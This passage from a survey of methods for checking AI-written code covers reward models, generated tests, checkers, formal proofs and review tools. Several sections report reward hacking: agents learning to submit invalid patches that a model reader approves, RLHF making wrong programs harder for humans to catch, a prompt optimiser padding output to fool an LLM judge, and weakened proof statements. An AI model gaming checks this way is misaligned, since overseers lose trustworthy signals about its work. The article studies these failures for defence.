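error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |share correct in bin *m* − average score in bin *m*|

If attempts that score about 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.3 between score and accuracy. A scorer trained on 500 attempts had an error of 0.481, roughly seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

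Shum and colleagues argue that calibration matters because a score equal to the true chance of success trains the model, on average, in the same direction as rewarding actual success would. Their derivation uses the simplest form of reinforcement learning. The method in their experiments subtracts the average reward for the issue and divides by the spread, so adding 0.2 to every score for one issue would not affect training. Poor calibration should therefore do harm only when it varies across attempts at the same issue. A and B also learned from different mixtures of attempts, and comparing them can't separate the effect of calibration from that of AUC. The comparison does show that a scorer's gains in selection poorly predict how well it will work as a reward.

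The finished SWE-RM worked well alongside tests. A model trained on test results plus SWE-RM's score solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. Training on the score alone brought faster progress at first but weaker progress later. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, the combination reached 35.7%, the score alone 33.0% and tests alone 33.3%. A model trained with a deliberately poor scorer reached 21.0%. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends basing rewards on execution wherever an oracle exists, and reserving model-generated preferences for secondary goals such as the quality of the reasoning.

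SWE-RM's results give mixed support to the idea that stronger agents make subtler errors. In one setting, a scorer had an AUC of 0.805 on attempts by Flash and 0.755 on attempts by the stronger Max, and the other variants also had lower AUCs on Max. But the finished scorer's AUC was lowest, at 0.748, on a weaker agent, OpenHands-LM-32B. The scorer was trained on attempts by Qwen and Claude models, so an unfamiliar style may have lowered its AUC more than subtle errors did.

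### Scorers that read and scorers that run tests

Another way to choose among attempts is to have a model write new tests and count how many each patch passes. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a scorer that reads the attempts, using 26 attempts per task from the paper's own agent. The agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt, and at least one of its 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of the tasks.

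| Method of selection | Tasks solved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scorer | 42.8% | 28% |
| Running generated tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both | 51.0% | 55% |

For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct fix. On a small group of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Jain and colleagues call these tests toxic.

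The reading scorer makes finer distinctions, but Jain and colleagues argue that it relies too much on what the agent says about its own work. When the scorer approved an incorrect patch to SymPy, most of its attention went to the agent's statements that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

The measurements support a weaker claim. The scorer's selections solved 42.8% of tasks with the record of the attempt and 37.6% without it, so the record was useful on the whole. Removing only the agent's thoughts lowered the figure from 42.8% to 41.4%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rest of the record, such as commands and their output.

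The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest reading scores. It then removes those that break more of the project's existing tests, ranks the rest by how many generated tests they pass, and uses the reading score to break ties. Adding only the existing tests to the reading scorer brought the result to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests as well raised it to 51.0%. Skipping the first step lowered it to 49.8%, probably because toxic tests could then rank bad patches higher.

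On the Qwen3-Coder-Max attempts, SWE-RM reached 74.6% and DeepSWE's test-running method reached 67.6%, so the two methods no longer look evenly matched. However, Shum and colleagues didn't compare SWE-RM with a newer test writer.

### Exploring the repository without running it

Zeng and colleagues named their scorer Dockerless after Docker, which projects commonly use to package code with everything it needs to run. Dockerless reads the issue, the reference fix and the patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break. A separate agent searches the repository for the answers, using read-only commands. The model then gives a verdict of 0 or 1, and the probabilities of the two verdicts form the score as before.

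On SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.667 for DeepSWE's scorer, the strongest open one in the comparison, and 0.759 for GPT-5.4 without special training. On Multi-SWE-bench Flash, the AUC was 0.721 for Dockerless, 0.629 for DeepSWE's scorer and 0.595 for GPT-5.4.

Exploration explains only a small part of Dockerless's 14.3-point lead over DeepSWE. With no questions, Dockerless still scored 0.783. DeepSWE's scorer reads the attempt and the patch but has no reference fix, while Dockerless and GPT-5.4 both had one. The five-point lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore the fairer comparison. Because Dockerless needs a reference fix, it is also limited to issues that someone has already solved.

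Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to train the model Qwen3.5-9B. They first trained it to imitate the 4,000 highest-scoring attempts out of 16,000, which raised its result on SWE-bench Verified from 59.6% to 60.6%. Imitating 4,000 random attempts lowered it to 58.2%. They then used reinforcement learning with three different rewards.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
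| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE's scorer | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Training with Dockerless came close to training with real tests, but even the real tests added less than four points on any benchmark. The Dockerless training also lasted only 50 steps, which gave the model little time to find patches that Dockerless wrongly approves.

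### Training a writer against a reader

The earlier formulas for repeated attempts treat a reviewer's false-acceptance rate as fixed, but training can raise that rate by changing the patches a model writes. Suppose 40% of the model's patches are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of those. Another 58% have ordinary errors, and it approves 10% of those. The last 2% have an odd flaw that the reviewer never notices, so it approves them all. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

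| Rounds of training | Patches approved | Patches correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 87% |
| 30 | 95% | 46% |
| 50 | 99% | 9% |

Training first improves the code-writing model by removing its ordinary errors. Then an unusual flaw gradually comes to dominate its output, because the scoring model approves code with that flaw slightly more often than correct code. The approval rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see nothing wrong.

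In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a related effect with human reviewers. They couldn't afford human ratings for every program during training. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two easiest tests of each contest problem. Ten students then judged programs from before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

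The students' approval rate rose by 14 percentage points after the model was trained, although its accuracy barely improved. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, false acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they often passed every test a student tried. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it wrote more correct programs, and false acceptance rose much less. The increase therefore came mainly from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

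*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a coding agent exploiting a model that reads code. The model receives the issue, the reference fix, the patch and the test code, then predicts the test report and, after that, whether the patch passes. Only one of its two versions reasons in writing before predicting.

When the agent was trained with the version of the reader that didn't reason, its attempts became drastically shorter after about 20 steps because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reader approved. With the reasoning version, training stayed stable, and the agent's success rate on the real tests rose from 52.0% to 55.0%. In a separate comparison on 4,000 examples, reasoning raised the reader's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

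The stable reader's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it approved about 27% of incorrect patches, so a substantial false-acceptance rate doesn't necessarily ruin training. The other reader's failure shows that training can go wrong even when the reader has access to the tests. However, Sun and colleagues show only one training run with each reader, and a longer run might have exposed a flaw in the stable one too.

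The reader in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had much less information. It saw only the issue and a group of four patches, with no tests, reference fix or record of the attempts, and it judged 72.2% of patches correctly. Comparing patches helped because models tended to accept incorrect patches when they saw each one alone. Xu and colleagues then used the reader as the only reward for training an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2% in under 300 steps, and test results improved as the reward rose. But the agent started out weak and made many ordinary errors, and an imperfect reader helps most at that stage.

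Whether a model learns to exploit a checker's flaw depends partly on whether it finds the flaw during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every attempt, and concluded that training exploits a checker's leniency only when the model can produce the behaviour that the checker wrongly accepts. With a language-model judge as the reward, the model's true score rose from 0.731 to 0.865, about as much as with the exact checker. In *Gaia2* (2026), however, an agent on search tasks learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to mistakenly approve them. Adding a style check stopped this.

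Such exploitation doesn't require changing the writer's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a system's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for the system's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, though the change added nothing of substance.

One possible remedy is to stop rewarding approval. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training a model only to avoid what the checker rejects, on the grounds that rejections are often reliable where approvals are not. This would suit a reviewer like Opus 5.5 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which rejected few correct patches but approved many incorrect ones. It would work less well with a reviewer that rejects much correct code. Xu and colleagues suggest still rewarding approvals,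 but periodically comparing them with real test results during training and updating the reviewer where the two disagree.

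## Reviewers that write tests or proofs

A reviewer that can't see the hidden tests can write its own tests and run them. For the first Django date patch, a reviewer could supply a single date, such as one in the year 476. Anyone could then run the patch on that date and see the crash, without having to trust the reviewer's opinion or follow its reasoning.

Most faults don't crash the program, so a test needs an expected output as well as an input. Unpatched Django, for example, printed "3" for the year 123, which is a fault only because the right output is "23". Running the code shows what the program does, but the reviewer still has to work out the expected output from the specification, and any misreading will also be in the test. In the averaging problem described earlier, a reviewer that overlooked the required `0b` prefix would write a test expecting `"11"`, and the faulty program would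 pass.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. A failed test proves that the program is wrong if the test's expected output is correct, but a program can pass many tests and still be wrong.

### Finding an input that exposes the fault

In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find such inputs. They collected 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 programming-contest problems, and had a correct human-written program for each problem. Each faulty program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests and gave wrong answers on the rest.

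Twelve models judged each program and, if they rejected it, wrote a test to expose the bug. In a separate trial, they wrote a test after being told that the program had a bug. A test counted as working if the input was valid, the correct program gave the expected output, and the buggy program didn't.

| Model | Rejected the program | Rejected it and wrote a working test | Told of the bug: valid input | Told of the bug: working test |
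|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.6% | 69.9% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.3% | 88.4% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 48.0% | 89.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.9% | 17.9% | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 71.4% | 49.9% | 86.4% | 61.3% |

The first column appears to cover only faulty programs, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The second column is more informative. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about the same number of programs, but Opus could usually demonstrate the fault and Gemini often couldn't.

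Models found it harder to choose an input that exposed the bug than to give the right output for it. When they knew about the bug, 63.8% of their inputs made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, and in almost all of those cases the model also gave the right output. Contest problems define the right output exactly, so working it out is easier than it would be for a bug report.

The models were capable of catching some of the bugs they missed. After approving a faulty program and then learning that it had a bug, a model wrote a working test about a third of the time, on average.

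A team could reject code only when the reviewer supplies a working test. This would prevent nearly all false rejections, because no valid test can break a correct program. But on these programs it would raise Opus's false-acceptance rate from 17% to 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 20% to 52%. The team would also need another way to check the tests' expected outputs, since it wouldn't have a correct program to compare with.

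In the last step, repair, models told only that a bug existed fixed 47.6% of the programs on average. Giving them a test they had written earlier lowered this slightly, to 45.9%, and making them write a new test before the repair lowered it further. According to Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* article for general readers, a test that misses the fault leads the model to change the wrong thing. When the tests did expose the fault, GPT-5.2 Codex's repair rate was 16.9 percentage points higher with a test written during the repair than with one supplied from outside. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate was 28.1 points higher with the supplied test.

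### Tests for real repositories

With a real project, the reviewer must also work out the expected behaviour from the issue. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran the tests against 82,579 patches. About a third of the patches passed the official tests. The table shows four of the agents, each labelled with the model it uses.

| Model | Tests reproduce the issue | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
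|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

A test reproduces an issue if it fails on the old code and passes with the official fix. Many tests that did this still misjudged other patches, though developers often treat it as sufficient evidence that a test is good. The last column is very strict because a single mistake counted as a failure, and each task had about 133 patches on average.

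These tests erred in the opposite direction from Li's model judges, which approved incorrect patches more often than they rejected correct ones. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted at most 11% of incorrect patches but only half of the correct ones. The odds that a patch was correct rose by a factor of at least 4.4 when it passed those tests, and by a factor of about 2 when GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of Li's judges, approved it. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different patches and Lu and colleagues had removed the issues that were easiest to reproduce. But the opposite tendencies may help explain why Jain and colleagues selected better patches by combining generated tests with a reading scorer than by using either alone.

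One of the issues came from Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed with the official fix, but it differed from the official tests on two behaviours that the issue doesn't mention. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

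The model's guesses about the requirement therefore differed from the official tests in both directions. The first disagreement may not be the model's mistake, since the labels come from the official tests, as Wu and colleagues point out. Lu and colleagues tried to screen out tasks with weak or overly specific tests, but they evidently missed this one, whose tests include a requirement about order that the issue doesn't state.

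### Checkers that reject everything

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked for a complete checker instead of a few tests. Given a task's instructions, an agent wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempted solution. In 47 of the benchmark's 222 tasks, the solution is a patch to a software project. In the others, it is a set of tool calls or a change to a simulated system such as a bank's. The researchers then ran the checkers on a total of 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate cheats.

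All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, the checkers failed to accept 30% to 79% of correct solutions and accepted at most 4% to 21% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers did best overall. They accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of incorrect ones. Cheats, such as faked signs of success, got past the checkers 0.8% to 13.6% of the time.

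In detailed records for nine models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. These checkers also make the false-acceptance rate look better than it is. For example, a model might write ten checkers, of which seven each accept 95% of correct solutions and 8% of incorrect ones, and three reject everything. On average, the ten accept 66.5% of correct solutions and 5.6% of incorrect ones, even though each working checker accepts 8% of incorrect ones.

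In one banking task, an agent had to submit a customer's card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations, but the list omitted a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. The checker rejected all nine correct solutions because they used that query. Before submitting the checker, the model tried to test it on its own solution, but the test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code. That solution didn't use the query, so the test would not have revealed the mistake. The model submitted the checker and acknowledged that it hadn't confirmed that any correct solution would pass.

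Running a correct solution first can prevent this. On a shopping task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the requested exchange, recorded the resulting system state, and wrote a checker that accepted all nine correct solutions. In another run, with different agent software, the same model based its checker on an exchange it had never successfully carried out, and the checker accepted none of them. Accepting one correct solution doesn't show that a checker is fair, so Yin and colleagues recommend also trying other solutions that the task permits.

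Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its overall score by about one point or less. On the tool-call tasks, with one kind of agent software, the higher setting led its checkers to accept 63 more correct solutions but 128 more incorrect ones. They rejected only three incorrect solutions that they had accepted at the lower setting. But in Shen and colleagues' Django experiment, higher effort clearly reduced false acceptance. Both results can be true if more effort helps a model examine a particular patch more than it helps the model anticipate every valid solution.

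### Judging a test without running it

A test is a program, so a model that judges a test by reading it can make the same mistakes as a model that judges a patch. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench tasks whose tests accepted incorrect patches. A Claude model wrote extra tests to catch those patches, and a model judge read each new test and decided whether it would pass on the official fix and fail on the incorrect patch.

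The judge's verdicts implied that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks. Rajan ran the tests and found that they had repaired only one. An earlier version of the study relied on the judge and reported nine of eleven tasks repaired, a count that included three tasks later found not to need repair.

Across four versions of the procedure, the judge endorsed 92 tests, and running them gave a clear result for 61. Of these, 31 worked, 14 failed on the official fix and so would have rejected correct code, and 16 passed on both patches and so caught nothing. In three of the four versions, Rajan ran each new test on the official fix before the judge saw it, which removed the tests that would have rejected correct code. Even then, only 26 of the 42 endorsed tests that could be checked worked.

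Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often such repairs fail, but 30 wrong endorsements out of 61 leave little doubt that this judge was unreliable. The remedy took little work, because the official fix and the incorrect patch were both available and the test only had to be run on each. A reviewer of a new patch has no official fix, so it can't confirm in this way that its tests accept correct code.

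### Comparing several programs for the same task

*Incoherence* is a way to look for errors without knowing the right output. A model writes several programs for the same task, and each program runs on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a bound. Let *E* be the chance that a randomly chosen program from the model gives the wrong output on a random input, and let *I* be the chance that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs. The two can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong. Each of these has probability *E*, so

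*I* ≤ 2*E*

If two programs disagree 10% of the time, the model's error rate must therefore be at least 5%.

Two invented cases show how well the bound works and where it fails:

- Nine of ten programs are always right, and the tenth is wrong on half of the inputs. The error rate is 5%. Two random draws from the ten include the faulty program exactly once 18% of the time, and it then disagrees with the other program on half of the inputs, so *I* is 9%. The bound implies an error rate of at least 4.5%, which is close to the truth.
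- All ten programs misread the task in the same way and are wrong on the same half of the inputs. The error rate is 50%, but the programs never disagree, so *I* is zero.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. Among tasks where at least one of the ten programs gave a wrong output, the programs disagreed on 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval, so checking for disagreement missed about a third of these tasks.

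Agreement among the ten programs was only moderate evidence that they were correct. On MBPP tasks where all ten agreed, the average error rate was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, it was 5%, compared with 11%. Some of the remaining MBPP error may come from the faulty official solutions that Farrag found. If ten correct programs all disagree with one of these solutions, the benchmark will count them as wrong, and this method will seem to have missed an error.

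More programs help, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the affected tasks, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Making the model's output more random had a similar effect, presumably because the programs varied more. Using several models might add more variety, though different models often make the same errors.

Valentin and colleagues emphasise that the method gives no false positives, but this is true only of tasks, not of individual programs. When one program in ten is wrong, the disagreement shows that there is an error but not which program to reject. The guarantee also assumes that each input has a single right output. If a task allows a list in any order, two correct programs can disagree. Correct patches in real projects can also differ in behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

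### What a proof rules out

Tests and comparisons cover only the inputs that someone runs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. The prover writes a formal specification, which states in a mathematical language what the code must do, and then a chain of logical steps showing that the code does it. A small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

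Such proofs used to take experts years. Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines that was proved to meet its specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

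The specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the compiled programs behind 239 of these tests exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

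These proofs mostly avoid the oracle problem, because a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. For the same reason, they don't show that a program gives the right answers. It would be impossible to prove that the first patch to Django's date formatter never crashes, but the original code could meet that specification even though it printed some years wrongly.

Proving that the output is correct requires a specification of correct output. In the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format, but few bug reports come with a specification that precise.

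The proof also has to be about the real program. Claude's proofs for the libraries covered compiled code, though they relied on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. When a language model writes its own simplified description of a program and proves things about the description, the description may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a data store, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the version in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Models made much the same mistake when they predicted a familiar function's usual output instead of the altered program's output.

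### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that code meets its specification, but not that the specification correctly describes what the code should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification includes a condition named `MaxCorrect`, which requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so its proof is valid even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

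Vempaty and colleagues measured how often verified programs are wrong, using a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the code and the proof. Hidden tests rejected 11.5% of the programs with accepted proofs on a set of short exercises and 14.8% on a set of LeetCode problems. The obvious explanation is that the specification misses the requirement, though faulty tests or errors in translating the verified code into another language could account for some of the failures.

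A program can even be "verified" without any check that its result is correct. Vempaty and colleagues also reran an earlier method with the same model, and the proof checker accepted 99.1% of the method's HumanEval programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed only more basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops.

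A specification can also fail by assuming too much about the input. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programming, a model's specification required a number *k* to be less than the count of distinct values in a list, although *k* could also equal that count. A proof under this condition doesn't cover the case where they are equal, so the program could do anything in that case.

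In the extreme case, no input satisfies the assumption, so every conclusion follows from it. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that translated a deliberately false arithmetic statement into formal language. The original statement was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model restricted *x* to whole numbers, none of which satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that a model rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

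Models write bad specifications more often on some tasks than on others. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of short problems, but only 81.3% of those that could be assessed passed a stricter comparison with the official specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a harder test, on graduate-level mathematics, in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements were well formed but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

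Once code is proved to meet its specification, a reviewer can concentrate on the specification, which may be much shorter than the code. A specification for finding the largest number in a list needs to require only that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. A reviewer can also run the specification on sample answers to see whether it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. The weak version of `MaxCorrect` accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, but a reviewer will notice the mistake only if they know that the answer should be 7.

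## Code review tools in everyday use

Developers usually propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the main code. Review tools comment on these requests, but a new request rarely comes with hidden tests or an official fix to check the comments against. To measure a tool, researchers therefore collect issues they know are real and count how many it mentions. The tool's *recall* is the share of known issues it finds, and its *precision* is the share of its comments that point to a real issue.

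### GitHub's benchmark and GitHub's reviewer

*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes a benchmark of representative GitHub pull requests, with an answer key that combines several sources of known issues. The leading entry in October 2026 was GitHub's Copilot code review at its Balanced setting. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes online, queried the leaderboard on 11 October and reported that this entry found 26% of the confirmed issues at 87.8% precision. So the tool was usually right when it commented, but it missed about three in four confirmed issues. GitHub made Balanced the default the day after that run, according to its *Copilot code review* (2026).

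GitHub has since changed the tool so that several models review each pull request independently. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that, at a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench's 219 pull requests. The best setup with one model caught 61.3%, so the pair missed about an eighth fewer bugs. These figures are much higher than 26% partly because they count only critical bugs. GitHub also used ReviewBench to develop the new settings, which may have inflated their scores.

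The tool now has three settings, which GitHub also tried on real pull requests:

| Setting | Reviewers | How it filters their findings | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, using three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

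Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite, and its estimated catch rate is ten percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, but tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests that included outside projects. Balanced had the highest precision of the three, but a quarter of its comments didn't point to a real issue.

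The estimates also depend on which issues count. If a tool finds two faults in a pull request, its recall is 67% when the answer key lists three faults and 25% when it lists eight. Companies that sell review tools have published very different figures for the same product. DeepSource, which sells a review tool itself, reports in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that Greptile reported 82% recall for its own tool on 50 examples from five projects. When Augment Code, a competitor, tested Greptile's tool on the same five projects, it scored 45%.

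### Human comments as the answer key

Past reviews are another source of known issues. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source projects, along with the comments human reviewers had made. Kumar excluded requests where more than 30% of the comments seemed to come from AI tools. Eight models then reviewed the changes, and a model judge decided whether their comments matched the human ones. When given a summary of each change and the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised.

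Kumar's conclusion that the models are far below human experts is based on a measure that gives people 100% by construction, because their comments are the answer key. A second group of human reviewers would also miss some of the first group's points and raise others. Human reviewers differ even on whether to accept a change. METR found that maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A fairer comparison would have new human reviewers comment on the same pull requests and score their comments in the same way as the models' comments.

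All eight models did worse when the prompt included more context. The first version was about 2,000 tokens. The second added material from the surrounding code, and the third also added test signatures, bringing the total to about 2,500 tokens. Performance fell sharply on issues that depend on unchanged parts of the same file, where the extra code should have helped most.

Kumar attributes this to models losing track of details in long prompts. That explanation is doubtful, since the longest prompt was only a quarter longer than the shortest, and all three were short for a current model. The added extracts may instead have been poor guides to the code. The result is also weak evidence about agentic review, in which the model chooses which files to open. In Ugare and Chandra's experiment, being able to open files helped mainly when a template specified what the models should trace.

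### More bugs found, more false alarms

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, built a benchmark from bugs that had already got past review. They started with the bugs in SWE-bench and worked backwards:

1. They took the lines that the official fix removed and looked up which earlier commits had added them.
2. They found the pull request that contained those commits, and dropped the bug if there was more than one.
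3. A language model judged whether a reviewer could reasonably have noticed the bug at the time. If not, they dropped it.
4. A model rewrote the original bug report as the comment that a good reviewer would have made.

This produced 584 cases, and Pereira and colleagues also prepared a smaller set of 174 hand-checked cases. The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so each bug had passed whatever review the project gave it. The third step makes the test easier than everyday review because it removes bugs that the model classified as impossible to catch by reading.

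A model judge sorts each of a tool's comments into one of three groups. A *bug hit* identifies the known bug, a *valid suggestion* makes some other sound point, and *noise* is wrong, irrelevant or trivial. Pereira and colleagues then calculate

signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) / noise

In one comparison, a reviewer that read the change only once missed some bugs. Another reread the change, looked for bugs it had missed and revised its comments. Pushing the reviewer to find more bugs also produced more noise.

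In an invented example, a tool reviews 50 pull requests with one known bug each and writes 100 comments, of which 15 are bug hits, 45 are valid suggestions and 40 are noise. Its recall is 30% and its signal-to-noise ratio is 1.5. Its developers then prompt it to look harder, and it writes 200 comments, of which 20 are bug hits, 70 are valid suggestions and 110 are noise. Recall rises to 40%, but the ratio falls to 0.8. The tool finds 5 more known bugs and makes 25 more valid suggestions, but it also writes 70 more noise comments, or 14 for each additional bug.

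Developers stop reading a tool's comments when there are too many, so companies have a reason to make their tools comment less. The leading ReviewBench entry fits this pattern, with high precision and low recall.

### What silence from a review tool means

A tool with low recall gives little reassurance when it makes no comments. Suppose 20% of pull requests have a serious fault, and a tool comments on 26% of those and on 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 pull requests, it makes no comment on 148 faulty ones and 760 sound ones, so about 16% of the pull requests without comments are faulty, compared with 20% of all pull requests. If the tool commented on 61% of the faulty ones instead, the 16% would fall to about 9%.

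A review tool can detect a fault without reporting it. At the Lite setting, Copilot publishes a comment only when enough of its four reviewers report the same issue. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of spotting a certain bug, and at least two must report it before Copilot publishes a comment. At least one reviewer will spot the bug 87% of the time, but Copilot will comment on it only 52% of the time.

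The other two settings use another reviewer to check the findings. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a file outside the change showed that the app already handled this case. Such a check can remove a false alarm without requiring several reviewers to notice the same bug.

The calculation above uses 26% as the share of faulty pull requests that receive a comment, but recall on ReviewBench is the share of *issues* that the tool finds. Suppose eight pull requests have four issues each, and a tool finds 8 of the 32 issues, a recall of 25%. If it finds one issue in each request, every request gets a comment. If it finds all four issues in two requests, the other six get none. A team that holds back every request with a comment would have a false-acceptance rate of 0% in the first case and 75% in the second.

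Many of the issues that human reviewers raise, such as an unclear name or a missing test, don't make a patch incorrect, so a tool that misses them has not approved a bug. CR-Bench comes closer to measuring false acceptance because each of its pull requests has a known bug. But a tool that misses the bug may comment on something else, and the developer may find the bug while dealing with that comment.

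paddo's records include some serious faults that Claude's reviews had missed and a second model then found. In one, a program counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. In another, one user could read another user's files. The records can't provide a rate, however. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found them, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

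### When a correct fix gets a comment

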